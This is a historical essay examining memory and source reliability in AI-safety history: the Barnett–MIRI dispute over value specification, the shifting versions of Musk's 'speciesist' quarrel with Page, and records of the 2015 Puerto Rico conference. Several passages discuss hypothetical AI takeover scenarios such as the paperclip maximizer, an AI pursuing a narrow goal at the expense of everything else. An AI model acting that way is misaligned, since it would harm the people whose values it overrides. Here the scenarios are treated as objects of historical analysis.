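Both sides of the dispute relied partly on memory. Barnett wrote that he could "distinctly recall" MIRI making a big deal of specifying values. Yudkowsky wrote that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. Bensinger vouched for Yudkowsky and Soares after ten years of working with them.

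But the old texts are still available. The most important are Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a paper and a talk by Soares, and a page on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky contributed to heavily.

| Text | Original passage | Barnett's reading | MIRI writers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 essay | A wish-granting device gets a woman out of a burning building by blowing the building up | It is hard to spell out everything we want | Human values are complex, so an AI would have to *want* something complex |
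| 2016 paper | Extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task" | It is hard to get human values out of data | It is hard to connect an AI's model of human preferences to its goals |
| 2017 talk | Mickey Mouse's magic broom floods the room, because his instructions left out other things he cares about | An AI would follow its instructions too literally | Even a small task is hard to turn into a goal that is safe to pursue to the limit |
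| Arbital page, about 2017 | A function that gives the true value of any state of the universe "probably solves the whole problem" | MIRI thought such a function was important and hard to find | MIRI never thought such a function was an important part of the problem |

The texts show that MIRI's writers distinguished between understanding and caring before GPT-4 existed, rather than inventing the distinction to explain the model away. In the abstract of his 2016 paper, Soares warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He reread the abstract during the argument and concluded that "this isn't hindsight bias, and is in fact a misunderstanding". Barnett agreed that MIRI had always made the distinction.

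They also support Barnett, because MIRI's writers did treat the choice of goals as a separate difficulty. In 2017 Soares said that most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the AI's decisions properly to the result. Bensinger recalled that MIRI had adopted the term "value specification" in 2014 for what it considered "a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem". Anyone who remembers MIRI worrying *only* about making AI care is mistaken, though Barnett wasn't sure that anyone at MIRI was claiming this.

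It is harder to establish how much of the problem they thought it was. In 2023, Soares wrote that he had "long said" the lion's share of alignment was aiming a powerful AI at anything at all, rather than deciding what to aim it at. The passage from the 2017 talk does not rank the two. Consistency bias could explain the difference, if Soares came to this view later and now remembers it as older than it is. But he may have held it all along and left it out of an introductory talk. He explained in 2023 that he had usually started with how fragile human values are because most audiences needed to hear that first.

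Barnett's best evidence is the Arbital page, which he quoted after Bensinger told him he didn't think MIRI ever considered an explicit value function "an important part of the alignment problem". On the plainest reading, the page shows that Bensinger's recollection is wrong. But the function it describes takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns human values "in all its glory", whereas GPT-4 takes a paragraph of text and gives roughly the answer an ordinary person would. Barnett thinks GPT-4's performance is good enough, and notes that Yudkowsky has said he isn't asking for perfection, only for AI that doesn't kill everyone. The passage doesn't make clear which standard its author had in mind, and Barnett was only assuming that the author was Yudkowsky.

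In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to the 2007 essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the example wasn't about an AI, and that the essay was about the complexity of what an AI would have to value. The essay's text supports his main point. The wish-granting device isn't sentient and doesn't take instructions in English, so its failure can't show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand anyone. He also wrote in the original essay that the only safe genie is one that shares all of its user's criteria for judging outcomes.

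But he spent much of the essay arguing that it is futile to write out a wish with all its exceptions, and he discussed what genies might do at "higher levels of genie intelligence". A reader in 2007 could reasonably have concluded that putting human values into words would be a big part of making AI safe. A reviewer of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* later found it implausible to deny that the essay is a parable about AI.

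The preface is a recollection, since Yudkowsky was explaining what he had meant seventeen years earlier. He is the only witness to what he meant, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. When he and Barnett argued about the essay again in October 2024, Barnett said he was responding to what Yudkowsky wrote, because what had been in Yudkowsky's head was "unknowable to me".

Yudkowsky objected to Barnett calling the essay's subject "outer alignment", the problem of choosing the right goal for an AI, as opposed to getting the AI to adopt it. Someone else had invented the term years after the essay. His objection was reasonable, and later vocabulary can mislead participants as well as their critics. Once a field has separate names for two problems, its members may remember always having distinguished them.

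MIRI's writers did remember being wrong about AI's progress in language. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 did before it could match humans at science. This is consistent with a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone who had written that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Hindsight bias would probably have made them remember expecting an AI like GPT-4.

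Barnett was also vulnerable to hindsight bias, because he read the old texts knowing what GPT-4 could do. A story about a broom that follows orders too literally looks much more like a failed prediction about chatbots once chatbots exist.

The students in the Nixon experiment had given their predictions as numbers, so the researchers could measure how far their memories had shifted. Nobody at MIRI seems to have written down a number in 2016 for how much easier alignment would become if a machine could judge outcomes as well as an ordinary person, and without one, nobody can measure how far anyone's memory has shifted since.

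Part of the disagreement is about how much GPT-4 helps with alignment, a technical question that even a perfect record of what everyone believed in 2016 wouldn't answer. In the comments on Barnett's post, one reader summarized MIRI's position as saying that human values are a small target, which an AI is unlikely to end up caring about by chance. The reader summarized Barnett's answer as saying that a programmer can now point to the target very briefly, by telling a program to ask GPT what is good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. A critic replied that a programmer could just as briefly tell a program to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered.

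Barnett's account of his own argument changed as well, though he was open about it. About a year later, in a review of his post, he wrote that he hadn't changed his mind but that his restatement was "not identical" to the original. He now argued against a belief he thought had been common on LessWrong around 2015, that an AI would pursue a subtly wrong goal with rigid literalness. Another reviewer, in their forties, found it easy to remember changing their mind as a teenager but much harder to recall major changes from their twenties and thirties. They suspected that this was common and that it explained some of the defensiveness in the debate.

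### The paperclip maximizer

In his restatement, Barnett used the most famous example in AI safety, an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as it can and does so at the expense of everything else. Nobody is sure who thought of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version in 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and Yudkowsky mentioned an AI devoted to making paperclips on a mailing list the same year. They moved in the same circles, and either could have got the idea from the other or from a third person. Source confusion arises easily among people who discuss their ideas.

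The meaning of "the paperclip argument" has shifted too. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the AI's goals. In Barnett's, the AI takes an English instruction too literally. Yudkowsky has since said that he originally meant an AI that ends up wanting some tiny, pointless shape, which might happen to look like a paperclip, although nobody asked for paperclips. His version suits MIRI's account of what it had always worried about, while the version with the literal instruction suits Barnett's account. If someone says they first heard the argument at a dinner in 2015, it is worth asking which version they heard.

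### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text for critics to answer. This also makes the community's history hard to write. When a position is spread over hundreds of essays, talks and comments, critics and defenders both have to choose which passages represent it, and they are likely to start with the ones they remember. Barnett also has more at stake than he did in 2023. The three published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and began by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

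There was a similar argument about how fast MIRI had expected AI to improve once it reached human level. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a commenter observed that people now say they hadn't ruled out the fastest scenario, not that they had predicted it. "Perhaps that's true, perhaps not", the commenter added. One participant said that Yudkowsky, in a chapter published in 2008, was openly undecided about the speed but stressed the need to be ready for the fastest plausible case. Readers could easily have remembered that emphasis and forgotten that he was undecided.

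Another commenter checked a recollection of this kind. They had written that in about 2017 Yudkowsky told them on Facebook that *deep learning*, the training of large neural networks, would not lead to human-level AI, and that he favoured symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. They thought he had clearly changed his mind since then. In January 2026 they reread the Facebook comments and found that they had misremembered important details. They added corrections to their posts, including one in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, and asked readers to treat their account as "unreliable memory".

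## What happens to a story that is told many times?

By the time a historian interviews someone about 2015, that person has usually told their best stories many times. One of Elon Musk's stories is that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google once called him a "speciesist", a person biased in favour of their own species. When Musk told it again in court in April 2026, Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called it "oft-told". Seven versions published since 2017 differ on when the quarrel happened, what the two men said and what it led to.

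Gradual change in a story over repeated tellings is called *drift*. It can affect the speaker's memory as well as the story.

### From event to anecdote

A story told many times starts to change because speakers pick the details that will amuse or persuade their listeners and leave out the rest. Marsh and Tversky (2004), in *Spinning the stories of our lives*, asked people to record what they told others about events in their own lives. The participants labelled 61% of their retellings as distorted, meaning that they had exaggerated, played down, added or omitted something, though they didn't regard all of these as inaccurate. According to In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?*, they also altered 76% of the events they told more than once, and said this was because they had different audiences. The In-Mind article misreports the 61% as a share of participants rather than retellings.

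Quotations are especially likely to become inaccurate as a story is retold. In a 1993 experiment by Wade and Clark, people quoted word for word only when the researchers told them to be accurate, not when the aim was to entertain. A speaker is likely to keep a line that gets a laugh, even if the person quoted never said it.

Each telling also gives the speaker practice at remembering the details in the story, but not the ones left out. After enough tellings, the speaker may remember the story better than the event.

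Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, tested whether a one-sided telling changes what people later remember. In one of their four experiments, 62 Stanford students read a murder story with seven incriminating and three exonerating facts about each of two suspects. The researchers then asked 37 of the students to write a speech urging a jury to convict one suspect, and the other 25 to write down what they remembered about one suspect. Twenty minutes later, everyone tried to recall the whole story.

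The students who had written as prosecutors recalled a larger share of the incriminating facts about the man they had accused than about the other suspect. They also made more errors that counted against him, such as attributing the other man's incriminating clues to him. The students who had written neutrally showed no such bias. The speeches had contained no more incriminating facts than the neutral accounts, so extra practice with those facts can't explain the difference. Tversky and Marsh think arguing a case gave the students a way to organise the story, which later guided what they recalled.

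In another experiment, 16 students read a story about two roommates and then complained about one of them in general terms. Most mentioned no specific event. They still recalled an average of 3.8 annoying things this roommate had done, compared with 2.2 for the other, although the story described nine for each.

These effects were small, and some fell just short of statistical significance. Letters of complaint biased memory more than letters of recommendation did. The students wrote only once, about fictional people, and waited only twenty minutes, so the experiments can't show what dozens of tellings over ten years would do. Tversky and Marsh found no sign that leaving details out made students worse at remembering them, although earlier research had found that practising some of a set of related items can make people worse at remembering the rest.

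*How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events* reports four studies in which people who told the story of a conflict later saw the blame more as their story had presented it. The shift appeared two weeks after they told a story about an invented conflict, and eight weeks after they told one about a real conflict in their own relationship. In the first study, it appeared even when the researchers had neutralised any bias in memory. Telling the story of a quarrel may therefore make someone surer of who was at fault, even if they remember the facts correctly.

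### When repetition helps

Going over a memory can also preserve it. Tversky and Marsh note that an early memory test generally helps people do better on a later one, which psychologists call the *testing effect*. This may be why John Dean remembered his own report to Nixon so well.

How retelling affects a memory depends on what the person practises. Eslick (2011), in a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, distinguishes recalling an event, which often emphasises accuracy, from retelling it in conversation, where people may sacrifice accuracy to entertain or to support an argument. Someone who wrote down everything they could remember on the flight home from Puerto Rico probably remembers more of the conference than someone who has been telling one funny story about it ever since. Early practice can also preserve mistakes, so the first account needs to be careful.

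### Details that come from other people

*Memory conformity* occurs when people adopt details they heard from others into their own memories. Gabbert, Memon and Allan, in *Memory conformity* (2003), showed the two members of each pair of witnesses different videos of the same crime, each with details the other lacked. Some pairs discussed what they had seen, and then each person took a memory test alone. 71% of those who had talked to their partner mistakenly recalled details they had picked up in the discussion. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

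Witnesses give more weight to people who seem confident or expert, and to people who would be awkward to contradict, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Eyewitnesses Talk, Justice Is Distorted*. Founders and funders of AI companies often fit that description.

The borrowed details in the experiment were true, since the other witness had seen them on video. Conformity can therefore make an account more complete but less useful for checking other accounts. An *independent account* of a point is one whose author did not learn that point from another account in the comparison. If two friends agree on a date after years of reminiscing together, one may have learned it from the other, so their accounts may count as only one source for the date.

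### Seven versions of a quarrel

Max Tegmark, who was there, published the earliest of the seven versions in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017). He writes that he ran into Page on 18 July 2015 at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley, California. They chatted about their children, and Tegmark recommended the book *The Day My Butt Went Psycho*, which Page ordered on the spot. Late that night, Page and Musk had a long debate about AI by the pool. Page argued that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about.

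Musk himself told the story at least three times in 2023. He told it to the television host Tucker Carlson in April, in an interview that The Christian Post and Futurism reported, and to CNBC in May. Fortune (2023) reported another telling in November.

Two longer accounts came out the same year. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, set the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation, set it at his 2015 party. The latest version is Musk's testimony of 28 April 2026, reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) and more fully in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

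| Date of telling | Teller | Setting of the quarrel | Witnesses | Words | Claimed consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Tegmark | Party in Napa Valley, 18 July 2015 | Tegmark and a growing circle of guests | Page accused Musk "at times" of being "specieist" | None |
| April 2023 | Musk, to Carlson | Page's house in Palo Alto, no date | "There were witnesses" | "OK that's it, yes, I'm a 'speciesist'" | The friendship ended over AI |
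| May 2023 | Musk, to CNBC | Long conversations, no date | None mentioned | Page called him a "species-ist" | "The final straw" |
| September 2023 | Isaacson | Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, 2013 | None named | Page said "specist"; Musk said "Well, yes, I am pro-human" | Dismay when Google moved to buy DeepMind |
| November 2023 | Musk, in Fortune | Page's house, no date | None mentioned | "Well, what team are you on Larry?" | "Discussions" with Page led to OpenAI |
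| December 2023 | Metz and colleagues | Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, July 2015 | Some of more than 30 guests | Page called Musk a "specieist" | "The last straw"; they soon stopped speaking |
| April 2026 | Musk, under oath | A meeting in 2015 | None mentioned | "What if AI wipes out all humans?" | OpenAI exists because of the insult |

### 2013 or 2015?

Isaacson's order of events makes sense only if the quarrel happened before the end of 2013. In his account, Musk argued with Page at the party and was "therefore dismayed" to hear, at the end of 2013, that Google planned to buy DeepMind. Musk and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet for an hour-long Skype call with Demis Hassabis, and Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. An argument in July 2015 can't explain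 any of this, because Google's purchase had become public about eighteen months earlier, in January 2014.

But Isaacson also writes that Musk often stayed at Page's house, brought up the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" late at night, and found Page dismissive. Those conversations would have given Musk reason enough to oppose the sale even without the party.

Isaacson's chronology has another weak point. He describes a safety council that Google set up after buying DeepMind, which met once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In his account, Musk thought the council was worthless, so he began holding his own dinners about AI safety and went to see President Obama in May 2015. Metz and colleagues, relying on three people familiar with the meeting, date the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, also at SpaceX, to 14 August 2015. If this was the same meeting, it can't have prompted a conversation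 with Obama three months earlier. Isaacson or someone he interviewed seems to have rearranged the events into a neater story of cause and effect.

The case for 2015 is better. Tegmark published his account only two years later and gives an exact date, 18 July, which suggests that he checked a calendar or an email, though he doesn't mention doing so. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two guests, put the argument on the first night of a three-day party. But 18 July was a Saturday, and a weekend party would more naturally have started on the Friday, so one of the accounts may be off by a day.

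Page also spoke warmly of Musk after 2013. He told the interviewer Charlie Rose in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. In a 2015 biography of Musk, he joked about Musk emailing to ask to stay the night. Fortune (2023) repeated both remarks in an article about Isaacson's book. The two may still have quarreled in 2013, but if so, the quarrel evidently didn't end their friendship.

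The better-supported date, July 2015, is hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony, though. Sam Altman had already proposed an AI lab to Musk by email that May, so an insult in July may have made Musk keener on the idea but can't have given rise to it.

There may well have been an earlier quarrel, because Musk and Page probably argued about AI several times. In November 2023 Musk spoke of "discussions" at Page's house, and in Tegmark's account Page made the accusation more than once in one evening. Friends who argue about the same subject for years tend to repeat themselves. Musk's memory of a single decisive insult may therefore be "repisodic", like Dean's memories of his meetings with Nixon.

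Musk and Page most likely argued in private before the DeepMind sale and again in front of guests at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, and someone later remembered or recorded the party as happening two years earlier than it did. This is an inference. Musk could have had two birthday parties in Napa Valley at which Page insulted him in the same way, but no named guest has described the first.

### What ended the friendship?

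Musk has also given more than one answer to this. He told CNBC that the insult was the final straw, but a month earlier he had told Carlson that Page "got very upset with me about OpenAI", as Business Insider reported. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying in court that Page "refused to speak to me ever again" after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's appointment in December 2015, five months after the party. Metz and colleagues wrote in the *New York Times* that Musk and Page stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk's answers are easier to reconcile with one another than with that account. He may have lost patience with Page in July, and Page with him in the winter. If so, "the final straw" describes only Musk's side of the break, and Metz and colleagues moved the end of the friendship closer to the party, the most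 dramatic scene in their account.

### How many witnesses are there?

The seven versions come from fewer than seven witnesses. Four come directly from Musk. Isaacson doesn't name a source for the party scene, but he gives Musk's retorts in full and follows Musk's side of the story, so Musk is the most likely source.

Tegmark wrote from his own memory. He wasn't neutral, since Musk had pledged money for his institute's research programme six months before the party, but he describes Page with obvious affection and doesn't treat the quarrel as a turning point. He published the insult six years before Musk's interviews with Carlson and CNBC and seven years before the lawsuit, so Musk did not invent it for the jury, whatever else in the story has changed.

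It is harder to say how much the *New York Times* account adds. It doesn't identify the two guests, and one of them could have been Tegmark, or even Musk, whose party it was. Tegmark calls Page's position "digital utopianism", and in the newspaper Page describes a "digital utopia". Both accounts also misspell "speciesist" as "specieist". Scholars who compare manuscripts treat shared mistakes as a sign of copying, but this one is weak evidence because the word is easy to misspell. Roytburg and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) spelled it the same way when they reported Musk's spoken testimony. The *Times* account also has details that Tegmark's book lacks, such as a fire pit and Page's prediction that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. These details must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from Tegmark in an interview.

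Musk's testimony is not independent evidence for the 2015 date. According to Futurism, he gave Carlson no date. The Christian Post then used Tegmark's book to place the remark at the 2015 party. By the time Musk testified, the date had been in print for nine years, and a major newspaper had repeated it. He may have remembered the year himself or picked it up from the coverage, as the witnesses in the video experiment picked up details from their partners.

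Page does not appear to have publicly described any of these conversations. CNBC reported in 2023 that he was not immediately available for comment. The public knows his side of the argument only from Musk, Tegmark and the unnamed guests.

### What changed in the telling

The insult is the most stable part of the story, while Musk's reply is different almost every time. In Tegmark's account, Musk asks questions. In his own interviews, Musk concedes the point sarcastically or asks Page what team he is on. In court, he testified that he had told Page his view was insane. These replies could all be genuine if they come from different evenings, or they could be embellishments added as the story was retold over the years.

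The change in Page's reported view matters more. According to Tegmark, Page thought a good outcome was almost certain, and Musk doubted it. In Isaacson's account, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans. In Musk's testimony, as quoted by Aaj News, Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Between the 2017 and 2026 versions, the disagreement shifted from how likely a catastrophe was to whether human extinction would be one.

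Tegmark may have softened what Page said, out of affection or because he was writing about ideas rather than a feud. Musk may have been remembering a harsher conversation that Tegmark didn't hear. Or the story may have become harsher as Musk retold it, as we would expect from the experiment with the prosecution speeches, since he has argued a case against the same person for years. We can't tell from public evidence which explanation is right.

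The insult also became more important as the story was retold. Tegmark doesn't describe it as having any consequences. In November 2023 Musk traced OpenAI to his discussions with Page in general, but in court he traced it to that single word. His lawsuit accused OpenAI of betraying its mission as a non-profit, so it suited him to say that it was founded out of concern for humanity. But he had been saying much the same before he sued, and someone with nothing at stake might have simplified the story in the same way.

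Even his words in court are slightly uncertain. Aaj News and Dawn reported the testimony nearly identically, but in one report the reason OpenAI exists "is that" Page called him a speciesist, and in the other it "is because" Page did. The difference is harmless and the court's transcript can settle it, but nobody has produced a transcript of what Page said by the pool.

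## What happened at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, and where do the accounts differ?

The quarrel between Musk and Page is known only from people's accounts of it. The Puerto Rico conference, held six months before Musk's 2015 party, is easier to check because its organisers published a programme, slides, a participant list, a group photograph and an open letter. Later accounts agree on the outline but differ over when Musk promised his $10 million, where the letter came from, how much the participants agreed and what the meeting led to.

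### The programme

According to the Future of Life Institute's programme, the participants discussed the economics of AI on the afternoon of Saturday 3 January. On Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis and two others spoke about how and when people might create human-level AI. The participants discussed law and ethics on the morning of Monday 5 January, the last day.

A three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" began at four o'clock that afternoon. An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical event in which an AI becomes able to improve itself and soon far exceeds human intelligence. The speakers were Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, and Elon Musk. The panel included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Shane Legg of DeepMind, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and the novelist Vernor Vinge. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived,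 and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds*, also put Musk on stage that Sunday afternoon. FLI had admitted no journalists, so McMillan, who was writing for *Wired*, must have got this from a participant or the programme.

FLI posted slides for Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn, but none for Musk or Hassabis, who may not have used any. Accounts of what those two said therefore rely largely on memory, as do accounts of the "free play/breakout sessions on the beach", which took up more than two hours on both Saturday and Sunday.

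On its page, FLI thanks Tallinn, itself and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, for "funding and organizational support", but doesn't say who gave which. Ten days after the conference, CSER (2015) wrote that Tallinn had paid for it and that CSER had helped to organise it. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER.

### Was Sam Harris there?

*The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's participant list that puzzled a LessWrong reader, has biographies of 77 people. The caption to the group photograph names 79. Only 72 people are in both, so the two lists cover 84 people in total, which fits the institute's figure of about 80.

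Harris is one of seven people who are in the photograph but not on the list. Another is Susan Young, whom FLI's page credits as a local organiser. The list is therefore incomplete, and Harris's absence from it is weak evidence that he wasn't there. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Harris also recalled going to an FLI conference in Puerto Rico and said that his friend Musk had brought him. The organisers may have compiled the list before they knew whom Musk was bringing, though this is a guess.

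Five people are on the list but not in the photograph, including the neuroscientist Christof Koch and Musk's friend Luke Nosek, who had tried to help him stop Google from buying DeepMind. The photograph's file name contains the digits 150104, so it probably dates from Sunday 4 January. The five may have been elsewhere at the time, left early, or never come. Without other evidence, the list shows only that the organisers expected them.

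The full caption discloses that someone pasted Anthony Aguirre into the photograph, but FLI's review of the year used the picture with a shorter caption that doesn't mention this. The edit doesn't distort the history, since Aguirre was in San Juan, but historians who see only the shorter caption may not know that the picture was edited.

Being on the organising committee is weaker evidence of attendance than being on the list or in the photograph. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig of Google were both on the committee but appear in neither record.

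### The other Puerto Rico conference

FLI held a second conference in Puerto Rico in 2019, which also began on 2 January. Someone who says "the Puerto Rico conference" in an interview may mean either one, and someone who went to both may combine them, as John Dean combined his meetings with Nixon. Harris's remark, for example, doesn't include a year, but the photograph places him at the first conference. The content of a recollection can also help identify the conference, since nobody in San Juan in January 2015 could have discussed OpenAI, which did not yet exist, or looked back on FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar, California.

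FLI's own listing doesn't help much with dates, because it shows the 2019 conference running from 2 January to 7 April, presumably by mistake.

The institutes' names also cause confusion. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, notes that Mallaby wrote "Oxford's Future of Life Institute" when he meant the Future of Humanity Institute. The reviewer thought most of the book was carefully researched. Staff from both institutes were in San Juan, so a participant could easily make the same mistake.

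### When did Musk promise the $10 million?

FLI made Musk's gift public on 15 January 2015. Siegel's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reproduced the announcement that day. In it, Musk said that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed, "so I'm today committing $10M". Sputnik's *Elon Musk Donates 10 Mln to Keep Artificial Intelligence Human Friendly* (2015) quotes a tweet he posted about the gift on the same date. But Conn (2015), in *2015*, FLI's review of its year, wrote that Musk announced the donation "at the end of the conference", which would be ten days earlier.

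Both dates can be right. The Future of Life Institute did not publish its notice of the conference until 11 January, so Musk could have told the participants about the money while they were still in San Juan and the public on the 15th. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* supports this explanation. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Tegmark described the announcement of the donation as the climax of the conference, which it could hardly have been if the participants had already been home for more than a week. The "today" in Musk's statement would then be ordinary press-release language.

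Conn's and Tegmark's accounts may not be independent, however. Conn worked for the institute Tegmark led and probably heard about the announcement from colleagues, since Conn isn't on the participant list or in the photograph.

Accounts from January 2015 don't mention that Musk's gift was announced to the participants. CSER wrote only that the news of it "follows Musk's participation" in the conference. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had sent much of its research staff, wrote that FLI "has announced an additional outcome from the conference" and that Musk "has decided" to fund a grant programme. That would be an odd way to describe something its staff had heard in person, although they may have been careful because the meeting was confidential. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reported the gift and the conference under separate headings and did not connect them. It is still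 most likely that Musk promised the money in front of the participants and the public announcement came later, and any of the other participants could confirm this.

It is harder to tell when Musk decided to give the money, and the timing matters because accounts differ on why he gave it. Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, in July 2015, that Musk gave it because he was impressed by how fast AI researchers were turning to the alignment problem. A 2015 forum post, *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, attributed the gift partly to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Musk himself cited the researchers, but he had also recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter, so he may have had both reasons.

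Soares's explanation works only if Musk decided to give during or after the conference. Musk was already worried about AI, and CSER described him as one of its advisers. Tegmark had been hoping that someone would fund the research, an outcome he called the "ultimate moonshot triumph". Musk may therefore have arrived in San Juan ready to give, in which case what he saw there only confirmed his decision. Messages between him and Tegmark from late 2014 might show when he decided.

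When FLI awarded its first grants in July 2015, the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* quoted Musk's statement without the word "today". The article said elsewhere that he had donated in January, so it misled nobody, but someone who copied only the quotation would not have known when he said it.

People also described the money loosely. Galef (2015) called Musk's $10 million a donation in the headline, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, and a "pledge" in the text. The first grants totaled $7 million and went to 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants. Conn noted that Open Philanthropy and Musk were both funding them, so a researcher who remembers getting a grant from Musk may have received some of it from Open Philanthropy.

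### Where did the open letter come from?

Accounts of the letter tend to treat it and a much longer paper as one document. The letter is a few paragraphs long. It recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and refers readers to the paper for examples.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the first drafts of both documents with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the institute. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) state in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that they drafted the paper with input from conference participants, and that it was the basis for the letter.

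The participants had apparently seen the letter by the time they left. One of them wrote on the Future of Humanity Institute's website that it had "circulated at the conference", although this entry dates from December 2015 and is itself a recollection. Conn wrote that nearly everyone had signed it by the end.

Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) reported the letter on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced the text the same day and reported more than 70 signatures. The copy now on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October 2015. That is probably when the letter was moved to the new website, which Conn says FLI launched that autumn. A historian who trusted this date would place the letter nine months after the conference, and after the grants for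 the research it recommends.

The number of signatures is just as easy to get wrong, although someone who remembers 70 and someone who remembers thousands can both be right. The count had passed 5,000 when the Future of Humanity Institute wrote about the conference, and 8,000 by the time of Russell and colleagues' paper. FLI's page now gives the total as 11,251 at the top and "over 8,000" further down.

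Soares wrote that the consensus in Puerto Rico "resulted in" the letter. But if a draft was circulating at the conference, the organisers had already worked out at least some of what the participants would agree on. A joke that appears in both the programme and the research paper suggests the same. In the programme, self-driving cars halve the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, and carmakers get 16,000 lawsuits rather than 16,000 thank-you notes. The paper's version has about 40,000 deaths and 20,000 lawsuits. The organisers presumably wrote the programme before anyone arrived, so this small part of the paper didn't come out of the discussions.

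Most likely, the organisers wrote a draft before or during the conference, the participants suggested changes and many of them signed, and FLI published the result six days after the conference ended. An early draft would show how much the participants changed, which the published documents don't.

### Did everyone agree?

Soares remembered arriving with the expectation that people would object to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but finding "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". Conn wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". In 2023, Aguirre described the mood similarly. He told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that the vibe had been positive and collegial, according to its article, which Magzter reproduces in part as *To Fear AI, or Not,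 That Is the Question*.

CSER's figure of more than 70 signatures on 11 January provides a partial check on Conn's claim. At least four of those signatories, Horvitz, Norvig, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, appear in neither the participant list nor the photograph. If "over 70" meant fewer than 80, no more than 75 of the 84 possible participants (about nine in ten) had signed by then. The true number could be lower, because other signatories may also have been absent. It could be higher if CSER counted only researchers and left out lawyers and business people.

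At the other extreme, FLI's selection of prominent signatories includes 42 of the 84. That is a minimum, because the selection omits some people who certainly signed, such as Tegmark. "Essentially everyone" is therefore plausible as a loose description, especially if Conn meant the AI researchers and not all the guests.

Signing the letter didn't commit anyone to much, though. It says that AI could bring enormous benefits, that there may be "pitfalls", and that research on avoiding them is important and timely. It doesn't mention superintelligence or human extinction. The research paper discusses AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, but Russell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' estimates of the chance of building it "vary widely". They argue only that the chance isn't negligible, and compare safety research to insuring a house against fire.

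Soares's sentence about the consensus has the same gap. He had expected objections to the claim that superintelligent machines are a serious risk, but he reported agreement on a weaker claim, that many challenges lie ahead. A reader could easily conclude that the participants had agreed on the stronger claim.

Some people accepted the weaker claim without the stronger one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is among the prominent signatories. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* article from November 2015, Khatchadourian (2015) quotes him calling the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex" and finds that many prominent AI researchers considered Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. Etzioni isn't on the participant list, so the article doesn't contradict Soares about the mood in San Juan, but it shows that the field as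 a whole had not been persuaded ten months later.

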